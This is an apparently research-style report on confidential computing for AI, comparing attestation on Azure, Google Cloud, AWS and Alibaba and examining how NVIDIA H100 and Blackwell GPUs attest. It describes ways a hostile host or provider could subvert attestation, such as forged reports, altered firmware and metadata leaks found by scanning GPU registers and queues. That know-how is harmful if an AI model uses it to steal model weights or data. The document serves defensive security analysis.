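In June 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google's servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Phones still accept only software that Apple has approved. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, evidence about any component that could leak user data depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's hardware shouldn't be enough to forge the evidence. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google Cloud, state that the platform meets Apple's security and transparency goals. Apple has promised to publish all the software for these servers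 and to give researchers access to live ones. It said the protections would arrive gradually during a preview period in the summer of 2026.

Meta's Private Processing uses a log run by an outside company, Cloudflare. The WhatsApp app refuses to connect unless Cloudflare has signed a proof that the server's software is in the log. The white paper concedes in a footnote that the log is a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, so users depend on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Trail of Bits also noted this dependence. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a separate audit of the message summaries, the log also includes hashes of the prompts that Meta gives its model.

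Meta releases its programs, revocation lists and list of authorised machines to what it calls eligible researchers, a narrower group than Apple's. Meta may delay a release, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that another company hasn't yet announced. Models and system prompts stay private, so outsiders can see from a model's hash that the model has changed, but not what changed in it. Hess and colleagues asked Meta to commit to a fixed maximum delay and to have an independent reviewer examine any release it must hold for longer. They also asked for open tools that would let researchers run the images on an ordinary cloud. By the end of their review, Meta had fully fixed six of the eight high-severity findings and partly fixed the other two.

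Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models for phone features. Gloria Z groups it with Apple's and Meta's services because the user's device likewise checks evidence before opening an encrypted connection, and adds that Google describes protected areas on its own AI chips as well as on GPUs. That comparison draws on the companies' white papers and blog posts. Researchers can look for design weaknesses in such documents, but to check what Google actually runs, they would need the released software and a log to compare it with. There is much less public evidence of either for Google's service than for Apple's or Meta's.

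## Attestation of virtual machines in commercial clouds

A company that rents a confidential VM chooses most of the software inside it, but the cloud provider chooses the processor and usually supplies the first software that runs in the VM. The company's attestation evidence depends on both the processor and that first software. On the large clouds, the processor is normally an AMD chip with SEV-SNP or an Intel chip with TDX.

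### What AMD and Intel chips sign

When a host starts a VM under SEV-SNP, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the CPU chip, hashes the VM's starting memory before any of it runs. Meta puts a kernel and a small file system into that memory. Public clouds normally load only the *virtual firmware*, the VM's equivalent of motherboard firmware, which then starts the bootloader and kernel. One reason is speed. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg (2024), in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, cite tests in which even a moderately large starting image made booting prohibitively slow.

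The hash also covers the starting state of each virtual CPU, so the same firmware gives different values on a VM with 8 CPUs and one with 16. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes signed files that list the correct AMD value for each CPU count and the correct Intel value for each memory size.

TDX works much the same way at launch, but Intel software called the TDX module takes the measurement. The two designs differ more after launch. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild the software that runs in TEEs, reports that AMD's evidence contains one measurement and TDX's contains five registers, four of which software can update while the VM runs.

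| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Measured at launch | Starting memory, in one field (MEASUREMENT) | Starting memory, in one register (MRTD) |
| Measured later | Nothing | Bootloader, kernel and more, in four runtime registers (RTMR0 to RTMR3) |
| The platform's own firmware | Version numbers | Version numbers and a hash of the TDX module (MRSEAM) |
| Free for the customer's software to use | 64 bytes | 64 bytes, and RTMR3 |
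| Signing key | One per chip and set of firmware versions | One made on the machine and certified by a key unique to the chip |

During a key release, the 64 free bytes carry the nonce and the hash of the VM's public key. RTMR3 is suited to measuring software the customer starts later, such as containers. Both kinds of evidence also show whether debugging is on. The host can read the memory of a VM in debug mode, so a verifier has to reject such a VM even if every hash is correct.

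AMD's Secure Processor signs its report directly, and AMD's certificate for the signing key leads to an AMD root. Intel's route is longer. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, and Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describe the steps:

1. Software in the VM fills the 64-byte field and asks the TDX module for a report. Only software on the same machine can check this report.
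2. The VM passes the report to the *quoting enclave*, an Intel program in a small TEE outside the VM, which signs it with an attestation key. The signed version is the quote.
3. A second Intel program vouches for the attestation key with the provisioning certification key, which the processor derives from secrets fused into it.
4. Intel's certificate for the provisioning certification key leads to Intel's root certificate, which the verifier already holds.

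Anyone who extracts a signing key from a processor, as researchers with physical access have done, can forge attestation reports. The customer also has to trust closed software from the chip maker, including the processor's microcode and the Secure Processor's firmware. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential AI audits, argues that this is tolerable because the chip maker already holds the root of trust and every user of the chip gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't use that layer to target one victim. The argument doesn't apply to the virtual firmware, which the cloud provider writes and loads into each VM.

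### Evidence signed by the provider

AMD's older feature, plain SEV, encrypts a VM's memory but gives the customer much weaker evidence. On Google Cloud, this evidence comes from a virtual TPM. Google describes SEV as "software attested" and acknowledges that it controls both the virtual TPM and the firmware that takes the measurements. It calls TDX "hardware attested" and SEV-SNP a hybrid, in which AMD's chip attests the firmware and Google's virtual TPM attests the bootloader and kernel.

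AWS, Amazon's cloud, offers SEV-SNP on some machines, but its best-known isolation product, Nitro Enclaves, uses neither chip maker's attestation. Nitro is AWS's own platform of custom cards and a small hypervisor. A customer sets aside part of a rented VM as an enclave, which runs as a second VM. The enclave has no network connection or persistent storage and can communicate only with the VM it came from. On request, the Nitro hypervisor signs a document containing hashes of the enclave's image, kernel and application, plus a nonce and a public key supplied by the software inside. The certificate chain ends at an AWS root, and AWS's key management service can be set to release a key only to an enclave with particular hashes.

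Nitro attestation suits a customer that wants to keep data away from its own administrators, or to show a business partner which code handles their shared data. Our company is worried about the provider, however, and AWS itself writes and signs the document that describes its machine. AWS's statement that its staff have no way to read customers' memory on Nitro machines may well be true, but the document can't prove it.

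### How the provider gets back in

Even with a genuine attestation report from AMD or Intel, a customer may still have to trust the cloud provider. Scopelliti and colleagues sort the evidence about a VM into five levels. Level 0 means there is no evidence. At level 1, the customer knows that the chip is genuine and up to date. Level 2 identifies the firmware that started, level 3 the kernel, and level 4 the operating system files and applications.

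A customer who stops at level 2 can be tricked into giving a secret to an attacker. Suppose an attacker has replaced the operating system on the VM's disk. The chip is genuine and the firmware is approved, so both checks pass. The malicious system then requests a report and puts the hash of the attacker's public key in the 64-byte field. The customer verifies the report, concludes that the key belongs to the protected VM, and encrypts the secret with it. The attacker can then decrypt the secret on an ordinary computer, so the check has given the customer practically no protection.

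The customer needs trustworthy measurements of the kernel and everything loaded after it. A virtual TPM inside the hypervisor can't supply them, because the provider can access its keys and registers.

TDX's runtime registers remove this problem, but they rely on the virtual firmware to measure the next stage. Malicious firmware could load an altered kernel, extend the register with the approved kernel's hash, and get a valid Intel signature on the false record. Firmware also runs inside the protected VM, so memory encryption doesn't protect the customer's data from it. To rule this out, a customer has to read the firmware's source code and check that rebuilding it produces the same hash.

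In March 2024 Scopelliti and colleagues tested SEV-SNP virtual machines on three clouds. All three reached level 4 if the customer trusted the provider. Without that trust, AWS reached level 2, Google level 1 and Microsoft's Azure level 0. Only AWS published firmware that outsiders could rebuild, and the researchers confirmed that its hash matched the signed report. AWS did not reach a higher level because its virtual TPM was in the hypervisor. Google's firmware was closed. Azure supplied only a report that the chip had signed at boot, with no nonce from the customer, so an old report could have passed for a new one.

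#### What has changed since 2024

Azure's design is unusual because Microsoft puts a layer called a *paravisor* inside the protected VM, at a higher privilege level than the operating system. *OpenHCL*, a set of slides by Oo, a Microsoft engineer, explains that this lets customers run Windows and older versions of Linux that were not written for confidential VMs. The paravisor contains the virtual TPM, which the hypervisor cannot access. According to Microsoft's description of the design, the AMD or Intel report covers the paravisor and the firmware, while a TPM quote covers the operating system. A hash in the report's 64-byte field ties the TPM's signing key to that report. The same hash covers another 64 bytes that the customer supplies. A nonce placed there would guard against the reuse of old reports, so the design's weakest point appears to have improved.

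The customer still depends on Microsoft's paravisor, which can see everything in the VM. Microsoft has since published the source code of its paravisor, OpenHCL. But according to Practical CoCo's *Reproducibility*, part of a guide to confidential computing, outsiders can't rebuild the production versions to check that they match the published code.

Google now signs a list of reference values for each firmware release and lets customers download the binary and hash it themselves, so they have something to compare with the chip's report. Scopelliti and colleagues thought an early version of Google's tool might raise its machines to level 2. However, their standard for doing without trust includes being able to inspect the source code, and Google offers the binary without it.

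Google's virtual TPM also hides some firmware changes. Google upgrades a VM's firmware when the VM resets, but keeps the value of register 0 the same so that the upgrade doesn't make customers' checks fail. Google recommends this register for policies because it is stable, but a customer who checks only this register will accept any build of Google's firmware. The launch measurement from AMD or Intel does change with the build.

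The engineer who blogs as deeglaze writes in *Transparency has value* that after the BlackLotus malware appeared in 2023, providers could restart VMs on repaired firmware faster than most customers could have arranged it. But a confidential VM can also restart on new, unannounced firmware, and the customer's verifier then receives an unfamiliar measurement. deeglaze wants providers either to publish their source or to let customers bring their own firmware, and to announce each release early enough for outsiders to review it. AWS and Red Hat have proposed a way to load a customer's firmware from the VM's disk, but deeglaze considers the interface too immature for wide use. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that some national cybersecurity agencies also recommend open-source firmware for confidential VMs.

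### Four clouds compared

| | Azure | Google Cloud | AWS | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | SEV-SNP, TDX | SEV, SEV-SNP, TDX | SEV-SNP; Nitro Enclaves | TDX |
| Virtual firmware | Microsoft, with its paravisor | Google | AWS | Not specified |
| Who signs | AMD or Intel for the firmware; Microsoft's virtual TPM for the operating system | Intel on TDX; AMD and Google on SEV-SNP; Google on SEV | AMD for the firmware and AWS for the rest; AWS alone for enclaves | Intel for the VM |
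| Who can verify | Microsoft, Intel or the customer | Google on SEV; Intel on TDX; the customer | The customer; AWS for enclaves | The customer, for the GPU |
| Can the customer reproduce the firmware's hash? | Not from source | From Google's binary, but not from source | Yes, from source | Not specified |
| Confidential GPU machines on sale | One H100 | One H100 with TDX, or one RTX PRO 6000 with SEV | Not confirmed | One or eight NVIDIA GPUs, in one Beijing zone |

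The independent studies of AWS cover only machines without GPUs, so the last entry for AWS remains undetermined. Azure's GPU machine has been generally available since September 2024. Hande (2024) announced it for two regions in *General Availability* and recommended it for small and medium-sized models. Microsoft lists only one size, with one H100 and 94 GB of GPU memory.

Google's two GPU machines give very different assurance. The H100 machine uses TDX, so Intel vouches for the VM. The RTX PRO 6000 machine, generally available since 7 August 2026, uses plain SEV. NVIDIA's signature covers the GPU, but the evidence about the VM that controls it comes from Google's own firmware and virtual TPM. A customer who is worried about trusting Google is therefore better off with the older H100 machine, but it is harder to get. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists it in three zones, against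 36 for the SEV machine. Customers can get it only as spot capacity, which Google can take back, or through a queue called flex-start, according to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*. Neither machine supports clusters of several servers, and customers can't attach TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to a confidential VM.

A similar gap exists on Google's machines without GPUs. Google offers SEV-SNP on only one machine type, which uses AMD processors from 2021, while its newer AMD machines offer only plain SEV. A customer can therefore learn little about who signs the evidence from the label "Confidential VM" on a price list.

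Alibaba is the only one of the four with a confirmed eight-GPU machine. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment* (2026) describes how customers can check the GPUs from inside the VM with NVIDIA's tools. Customers download the tools from an Alibaba address and use Alibaba's service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. The revocation check doesn't use a nonce, so an old response could hide a recent revocation until that response expires. A remote customer would also need evidence about the VM that ran the tools, because altered software there could print a success message regardless of what the GPU reported.

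### Who checks the evidence

Using the provider's own verifier takes the least work. When an Azure confidential VM starts on AMD hardware, the chip's report goes to Microsoft Azure Attestation, and Microsoft's key store can release secrets based on the result. Google's equivalent collects certificates from the hardware makers, applies reference values and rules that Google maintains, and returns a signed token that other services accept. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says that, among ordinary confidential VMs, only SEV machines can use this service, and recommends it only "if your trust model allows it". Our company's trust model doesn't allow it, because Google would be judging evidence about its own machine.

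Intel sells an outside verification service called Intel Trust Authority. The customer sends it a TDX quote and gets back a signed token with the measurements, the debug setting, the state of the platform's security updates, and the policies that the VM met or failed. For TDX, the customer already depends on Intel as the chip maker, so the service adds no new company to trust, but it does add an online service that can have bugs or go down. For a machine with a GPU, Intel Trust Authority passes the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service by default, and if that service is unavailable, the customer gets no token (Intel, 2026).

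An outside verifier can't make up for evidence that the provider controls. On Azure, Intel checks the TPM quote with a key that Microsoft's paravisor created. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that no third-party service could raise the levels they found, because each has to start from the same firmware and virtual TPM.

A customer can also verify the attestation itself with free tools. For TDX, it fetches Intel's certificates, revocation lists and security-update data, verifies the signatures, and compares each register with its own reference values. The customer then doesn't rely on anyone else's verdict, but has to keep up with every change. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record that in October 2025 a firmware update changed the format of AMD's reports, which could break programs written for the old one. In mid-2025, remote attestation also failed on two new Linux releases, and Google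 told customers to go back to older ones. The notes list two TDX firmware vulnerabilities and one in SEV-SNP between February and August 2026. After each notice, a careful customer has to work out which versions to stop accepting.

The extra work is probably worth it for a company about to hand over valuable model weights. The company could also require both its own attestation result and Intel's before releasing the key.

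### The CENSUS audit of Google's H100 machines

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security firm CENSUS, is the most detailed independent account of an H100 machine with TDX on a commercial cloud. CENSUS tested Google's machines while they were still in private preview. It obtained TDX quotes and checked them both with Intel Trust Authority and by hand, then examined the GPU with NVIDIA's service.

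To test whether a customer could predict the measurements, they took a standard Ubuntu image, packed its kernel, initial file system and command line into one file, and started it on Google Cloud. They then compared the expected values with the quote:

| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| RTMR1 (boot software) | Exact match |
| The launch measurement, MRTD | Reproducible with Google's tool, but without access to the firmware's source |
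| RTMR0 | Not calculated in advance, because runtime and kernel events make it vary |
| Intel's quoting enclave | Rebuilt from source, with a matching hash |
| Intel's TDX module | No way to rebuild it at the time |

These are good results for the parts that a customer supplies. The signatures and certificate chains also worked as documented. The remaining gaps were in software supplied by other companies. CENSUS concluded that a customer could trust Google's firmware only by accepting it blindly or reverse engineering it. For the TDX module, a customer had to take a known-good hash on trust, and the field meant to identify the module's signer was empty.

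Two of the findings concern Intel. The first is that Intel can compute any processor's private provisioning certification key, because it keeps a copy of one of the secrets in the chip. Intel could therefore re-sign an altered quote with a valid certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, and a customer who relies on TDX has to trust Intel's hardware anyway. The second, more practical finding is that a customer who accepts a token from Intel Trust Authority without comparing it with the original quote is trusting the online service instead of the hardware. The testers found a bug in the service that showed why the comparison matters, and reported it to Intel.

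CENSUS couldn't check the CPU and GPU together through Intel on Google Cloud, so it had to link the two checks itself. The testers couldn't divide the H100 between several tenants, and an NVIDIA driver newer than the recommended one crashed the VM's kernel. CENSUS also warned that sealing a disk key to the virtual TPM lets a VM restart without contacting a key broker, so the owner can't revoke the key from outside.

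Google made the H100 machine generally available on 31 July 2025, three months after the audit. According to *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026), it has since made both Intel Trust Authority and H100-generation GPUs generally available in Confidential Space, its restricted environment for running containers. Intel's June 2026 documentation describes joint checks for up to eight GPUs on "certain" clouds. The objection to closed firmware still applies. Google also lists a known fault in which one mismatched measurement can make a GPU check fail. Customers then have to stop the VM completely and start it again, because an ordinary reboot doesn't help. An operator who sees this often may learn to treat failed attestation as a nuisance rather than a security warning.

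### On sale and in use

Confidential VMs without GPUs are established products. Google made its version generally available in December 2020 with SEV, and added SEV-SNP and TDX in 2024. No independent body appears to publish a count of the customers who use confidential VMs. Counting the Azure VMs that run OpenHCL, Microsoft's paravisor, wouldn't provide this figure, because OpenHCL serves ordinary VMs as well as confidential ones, according to Windows Report's *Introducing OpenHCL*.

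Cloud providers publish examples of customers. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* names the messaging company Symphony and advertisers who match their customer data with Google's inside Confidential Space. These are real uses, but Google selected them, so they don't show how common such uses are.

Even a good count of confidential VMs would mostly measure the use of memory encryption, which a customer can turn on by choosing a machine type, without checking the attestation evidence. Members of the public who use a service running in a confidential VM are even further removed from these checks. Koirala, Vuong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vordr* that current systems are built for the provider and the VM's owner, although many of these VMs now process other people's data.

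The clearest sign that TEEs are heavily used comes from cryptocurrency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) reports that block builders using TEEs construct nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. This shows that businesses can run TEEs routinely with money at stake, but it doesn't show that companies renting GPUs do so.

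## How an NVIDIA GPU attests itself

AMD's and Intel's evidence covers a confidential VM but not the GPU attached to it, which has its own processors, firmware and memory. The GPU's cores work on unencrypted data, so our company's weights have to be stored unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Before releasing the key, the company needs evidence that the GPU is genuine, runs approved firmware and blocks the host from that memory. NVIDIA's H100, part of its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU to provide this evidence.

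NVIDIA has published overviews of the design but no full specification. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, MLSys 2026), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University. The researchers attached one H100 to a confidential VM on an AMD server and added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers. Much of the remaining software is closed, so they intercepted its calls to other components and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

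### From power-on to running firmware

Three small processors on the H100 do most of the security work, apart from the cores that run AI models. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks other firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and exchanges commands with NVIDIA's driver in the VM. The third, called SEC2, sets up the protected memory, checks and decrypts material arriving from the VM, and wipes memory after use. A start in confidential mode runs like this:

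1. An administrator of the host turns on confidential mode. The card stores the setting, which takes effect at the next reset.
2. The reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it, so nothing remains from the previous customer. Firmware also sets up a firewall against the host.
3. Fixed code in the FSP checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP's own firmware. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks it as well.
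4. The VM starts and loads the driver, which brings firmware for the GSP. The driver puts this firmware in memory that the host can reach, and sends the FSP its address, hashes and signatures.
5. The FSP copies the first piece into the GPU, checks its signature and starts it. That piece then copies, checks and starts the main GSP firmware.

The host can alter the firmware while it is in shared memory, but the altered copy then fails the signature check. The GPU copies each piece before checking it, so the host can't swap the firmware between the check and the launch.

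These steps are a form of secure boot, so an old release with a security hole still passes. The customer needs the attestation report to learn which release is running.

### Two keys in each GPU

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses in each H100. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. Until those copies are destroyed, customers depend on NVIDIA's factory to protect the private key.

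The GPU signs reports with an attestation key that is separate from its identity key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. As in DICE, different firmware gives a different attestation key. Because the GPU makes the certificate itself, NVIDIA doesn't have to issue a new one after every firmware update. The certificate contains an identifier for the firmware, which the verifier compares with the report.

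### The session with the driver

As the GSP starts, the driver opens a session with it using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets devices authenticate themselves and exchange keys. The two sides run a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a way to agree on a secret over a line that others can read. From this secret they derive all the keys that protect traffic between the VM and the GPU. Gu and colleagues found 44 of them:

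| Part of the GPU | Keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Management commands, small memory transfers, fault reports |
| SEC2 | 6 | Commands and data sent to SEC2, including orders to wipe memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Larger transfers in both directions |

The copy engines need so many keys because there are eight engines, and each has separate keys for the two directions of transfer and for user programs and the kernel.

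The host controls PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU, and the H100 can't read the VM's private memory. To load a model, the VM encrypts the weights and places them in a *bounce buffer*, memory that the host can also read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the GPU's protected memory. Results return the same way. The VM and the GPU both count messages and use the count in the encryption, so if the host records a message and sends it again, decryption fails.

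If the driver exits, it destroys the keys, and the GPU can't start a new session until it has reset and wiped its memory. A replacement driver therefore can't take over a GPU that still holds the weights. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) tells operators to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded, because the driver would otherwise shut down whenever the GPU fell idle.

### What the host can still read

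On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and change a GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe. Confidential mode blocks them from most of the GPU's memory, called the protected region, and hides most of the registers. According to Nertney, it also turns off the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Technicians who use the server's remote management controller see only basic information about the card's health.

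To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acted as a hostile host. It read the whole 16 MB register space of an H100 in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on:

| Result of a read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

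The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. Those that remain may be harmless, since the host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of its registers do. The researchers called on the company to explain what the exposed registers are for and why the host needs them. The program only read the registers, so the test doesn't show which ones a host could change.

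### Checking the report

The verifier sends a nonce to the GPU through the driver and gets back a signed report. It then works through these steps:

1. It assembles a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates, but the verifier replaces the root with its own stored copy, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one.
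2. It asks NVIDIA whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. These queries use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a common standard for such questions.
3. It checks the report's signature, the nonce and the firmware identifier.
4. It reads two version numbers in the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. For each, it downloads a *Reference Integrity Manifest* (RIM), NVIDIA's signed file of reference values for that version.
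5. It checks the signature and revocation status of both RIM files in the same way as the GPU's certificates.
6. It compares the measurements with the values that the RIM files allow. The report has 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

A single mismatch means the GPU isn't in the expected state, but the cause can be harmless. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels with fuses, which changes the measurements. With drivers older than version 550.127.05, a genuine GPU repaired this way could fail the comparison. In an advisory, NVIDIA tells customers to upgrade and gives them an explanation to pass to their security teams.

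The revocation answers need their own protection against replay. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the list of results that its verifiers return, includes a field showing whether each OCSP answer contained the nonce from the query. A customer who accepts only answers with a matching nonce avoids the problem of old answers in Alibaba's set-up.

### What a passing report leaves out

A passing report shows that the GPU is genuine and that its measured configuration matches NVIDIA's reference values. It also includes the firmware and driver package versions the GPU reports. NVIDIA's list of results also covers the hardware model, secure boot and debugging. No field identifies the AI model or program the GPU is running, so two GPUs can return the same measurements while one serves our company's model and the other runs something else.

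According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, the driver measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. In the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer had reported that the GPU still passed the RIM comparison after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver.

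The driver holds the session keys, so a malicious driver could open a valid session with a genuine GPU, pass every GPU check, and copy the weights to the host. The GPU's evidence can't reveal this, so the confidential VM's measurements have to cover the kernel driver, the program that runs the model, and the weights.

### A verifier in the VM or at NVIDIA

NVIDIA publishes the source code of a verifier that customers can run inside the VM. It also runs the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which does the checks on NVIDIA's servers.

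| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Usual location | Inside the confidential VM | NVIDIA's servers |
| Reference values | NVIDIA's RIM service | NVIDIA's RIM service |
| Revocation status | NVIDIA's OCSP service | NVIDIA's OCSP service |
| What a remote company has to trust besides the GPU | The VM image that contains the verifier | NVIDIA's service and its rules |
| If NVIDIA's services are down | Can use stored files, which may be out of date | Gives no result |

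A customer who runs the verifier locally still depends on NVIDIA. Intel, whose own service can use one, notes that a local GPU verifier avoids the live call to NRAS but still gets the RIM files and revocation status from NVIDIA. A customer without an internet connection can use stored copies, but then might not learn of a recent revocation.

As with Alibaba's tools, a remote company can rely on a local result only if it has also verified the VM. NRAS solves part of this problem by returning signed tokens, one with the overall verdict and one with details for each device. The company can verify the signatures with NVIDIA's public keys.

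The company should supply the nonce itself and check that the token contains it. In the 2023 design that Nertney describes, NVIDIA's software generates the nonce, and NRAS stores it for 24 hours to reject repeats. But each server instance keeps its own record of past nonces, so an instance might accept old evidence that was first sent to another. The service can also apply a policy that passes a GPU despite a known mismatch, so a strict customer should check the measurement result as well as the overall verdict.

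Many customers will probably leave the GPU half of the check to NVIDIA. In May 2026, Red Hat published a guide to running confidential containers with GPUs on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes. In the guide's strict configuration, the key broker checks the CPU evidence itself and sends the GPU evidence to NRAS. The customer has to supply reference values for the CPU but not for the GPU. This saves work, but it means that NVIDIA makes the hardware, writes the firmware, supplies the reference values and verifies the evidence.

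### Who enforces a failed check

Published descriptions differ on whether the GPU itself blocks work after failing attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation evidence validates, which would mean that the hardware enforces the result. NVIDIA's overview calls attestation a "gatekeeper". A later white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that programs for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, can run only after attestation succeeds.

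The operating instructions describe a weaker arrangement. A GPU in confidential mode can't run workloads until somebody marks it "ready". NVIDIA's documentation for its attestation software states that passing the check doesn't do this automatically. The user or the management software has to do it, with this command:

`nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`

The command includes no attestation result, so an administrator inside the VM could run it after a failed check or without any check. Google Cloud tells customers to run it after each reboot, directly after a query that shows whether confidential mode is on. NVIDIA's local verifier can set the ready state based on its own result, but only if the customer runs the verifier with administrator rights.

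The hardware and its firmware therefore enforce the signature checks, the firewall and the encrypted session, while software in the VM acts on the attestation result. The claim about session keys is hard to reconcile with the start-up order in NVIDIA's white papers, where the driver and GPU agree on their keys before the verifier evaluates the report. The claim may loosely describe the ready state.

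The ready state can stop a careful VM owner from using an unchecked GPU by mistake, but it does little for a remote company that doesn't control the VM's software. Such a company has to withhold its own key until the evidence passes. Under Red Hat's default policy, for example, the broker releases a secret only if the CPU and GPU evidence both pass. The company also needs proof that the CPU and GPU evidence came from the same machine.

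NVIDIA treats attestation as a check that usually runs once, at start-up. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* recommends also repeating it occasionally from inside the VM while the GPU is working. This could detect a change in the GPU's measured configuration, but not a compromise of the VM's software.

### Metadata outside the encryption

Gu and colleagues also examined six paths that carry data between the VM and the GPU. NVIDIA added confidential mode to a large body of older software, and each path needed its own changes. The contents of most messages were encrypted, but several paths left information about those messages in memory that the host could read:

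| Path | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Encrypted contents, but readable headers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents, but timing that hints at their size |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted contents, but a visible counter that shows when an error occurs |
| Automatic movement of memory between CPU and GPU | Mostly protected, but with exposed queue positions in the channel that sets it up |
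| Orders to wipe memory | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA programs, their data and the model's weights | Unknown, because the software is closed |

A host could use such a leak against the command path. The driver and the GSP share a table of 129 memory addresses that leads to their message queues. The host doesn't know where the table is, but the table's first entry contains its own address. A hostile host can therefore search memory page by page for a number that matches the address where it is stored. Once it finds the table, it can locate every active message and read its header. For longer messages, the number of parts can reveal the type of command with high accuracy.

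The host could also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but it couldn't write a new command because it lacks the key. The other leaks are smaller. Among 4,394 transfers through the GSP, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones.

None of this gave the researchers any weights or user data, and they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The "unknown" in the last row matters more to our company because that path carries the model. NVIDIA states that the copy engines encrypt this data. The researchers could see CUDA software fetching the right keys but had to infer how it used them.

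Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper doesn't include a reply from the company. They recommend encrypting the exposed metadata and hiding the timing differences. They tested with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and NVIDIA had reached the 595 series by 2026, so later releases may have fixed some of these problems.

### What Blackwell changed

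Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, keeps the same basic scheme. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each GPU still has a private key fused during manufacture, and NRAS still compares the GPU's evidence with RIM files. The data-centre models also encrypt NVLink, the connection between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted when one VM uses eight GPUs.

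Blackwell hardware can also work without the bounce buffer by using two standards. One encrypts the PCIe link, and the other, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), lets a confidential VM admit a device into its protected environment. Once the VM has accepted the GPU's evidence, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly. The CPU would block a GPU that the VM hadn't accepted, which would bring hardware closer to enforcing the attestation result. Direct access should also remove some of the exposed queues, since the VM and GPU would no longer need to exchange everything through memory that the host can read.

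Software support for direct access has taken longer to arrive than the chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur still described direct access as a future option in August 2025. Hopper and Blackwell both still used bounce buffers under NVIDIA's 590 driver, according to release notes cited by Gu and colleagues. Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow in later releases. A customer can't assume that a Blackwell GPU uses direct access, because the CPU, firmware and driver must all support it too.

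### How much outsiders can inspect

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers and verifier, but not of the GPU firmware, the CUDA runtime or the user-mode part of the driver. Nertney explains that NVIDIA has encrypted GPU firmware since its T4 generation to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws. The encryption also stops independent researchers from searching it.

Outsiders can't be sure which processor does what. Speakers at GTC, NVIDIA's conference, said in 2023 that the FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, but the company's patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think the work moved from one to the other as the design developed. They argue that the difference doesn't affect security, because a customer has to trust both processors anyway. On Blackwell, the driver's code suggests that SEC2 can also start the GSP, which was the FSP's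 job on the H100.

The RIM files have the same limits as any signed manifest, and customers can't rebuild the firmware from source to check it. The developer who tested the modified driver also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply didn't offer a way. Our company can therefore verify that the GPU's firmware is what NVIDIA released, but has to trust NVIDIA that the release is safe.

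## Tying the proof to the right machine

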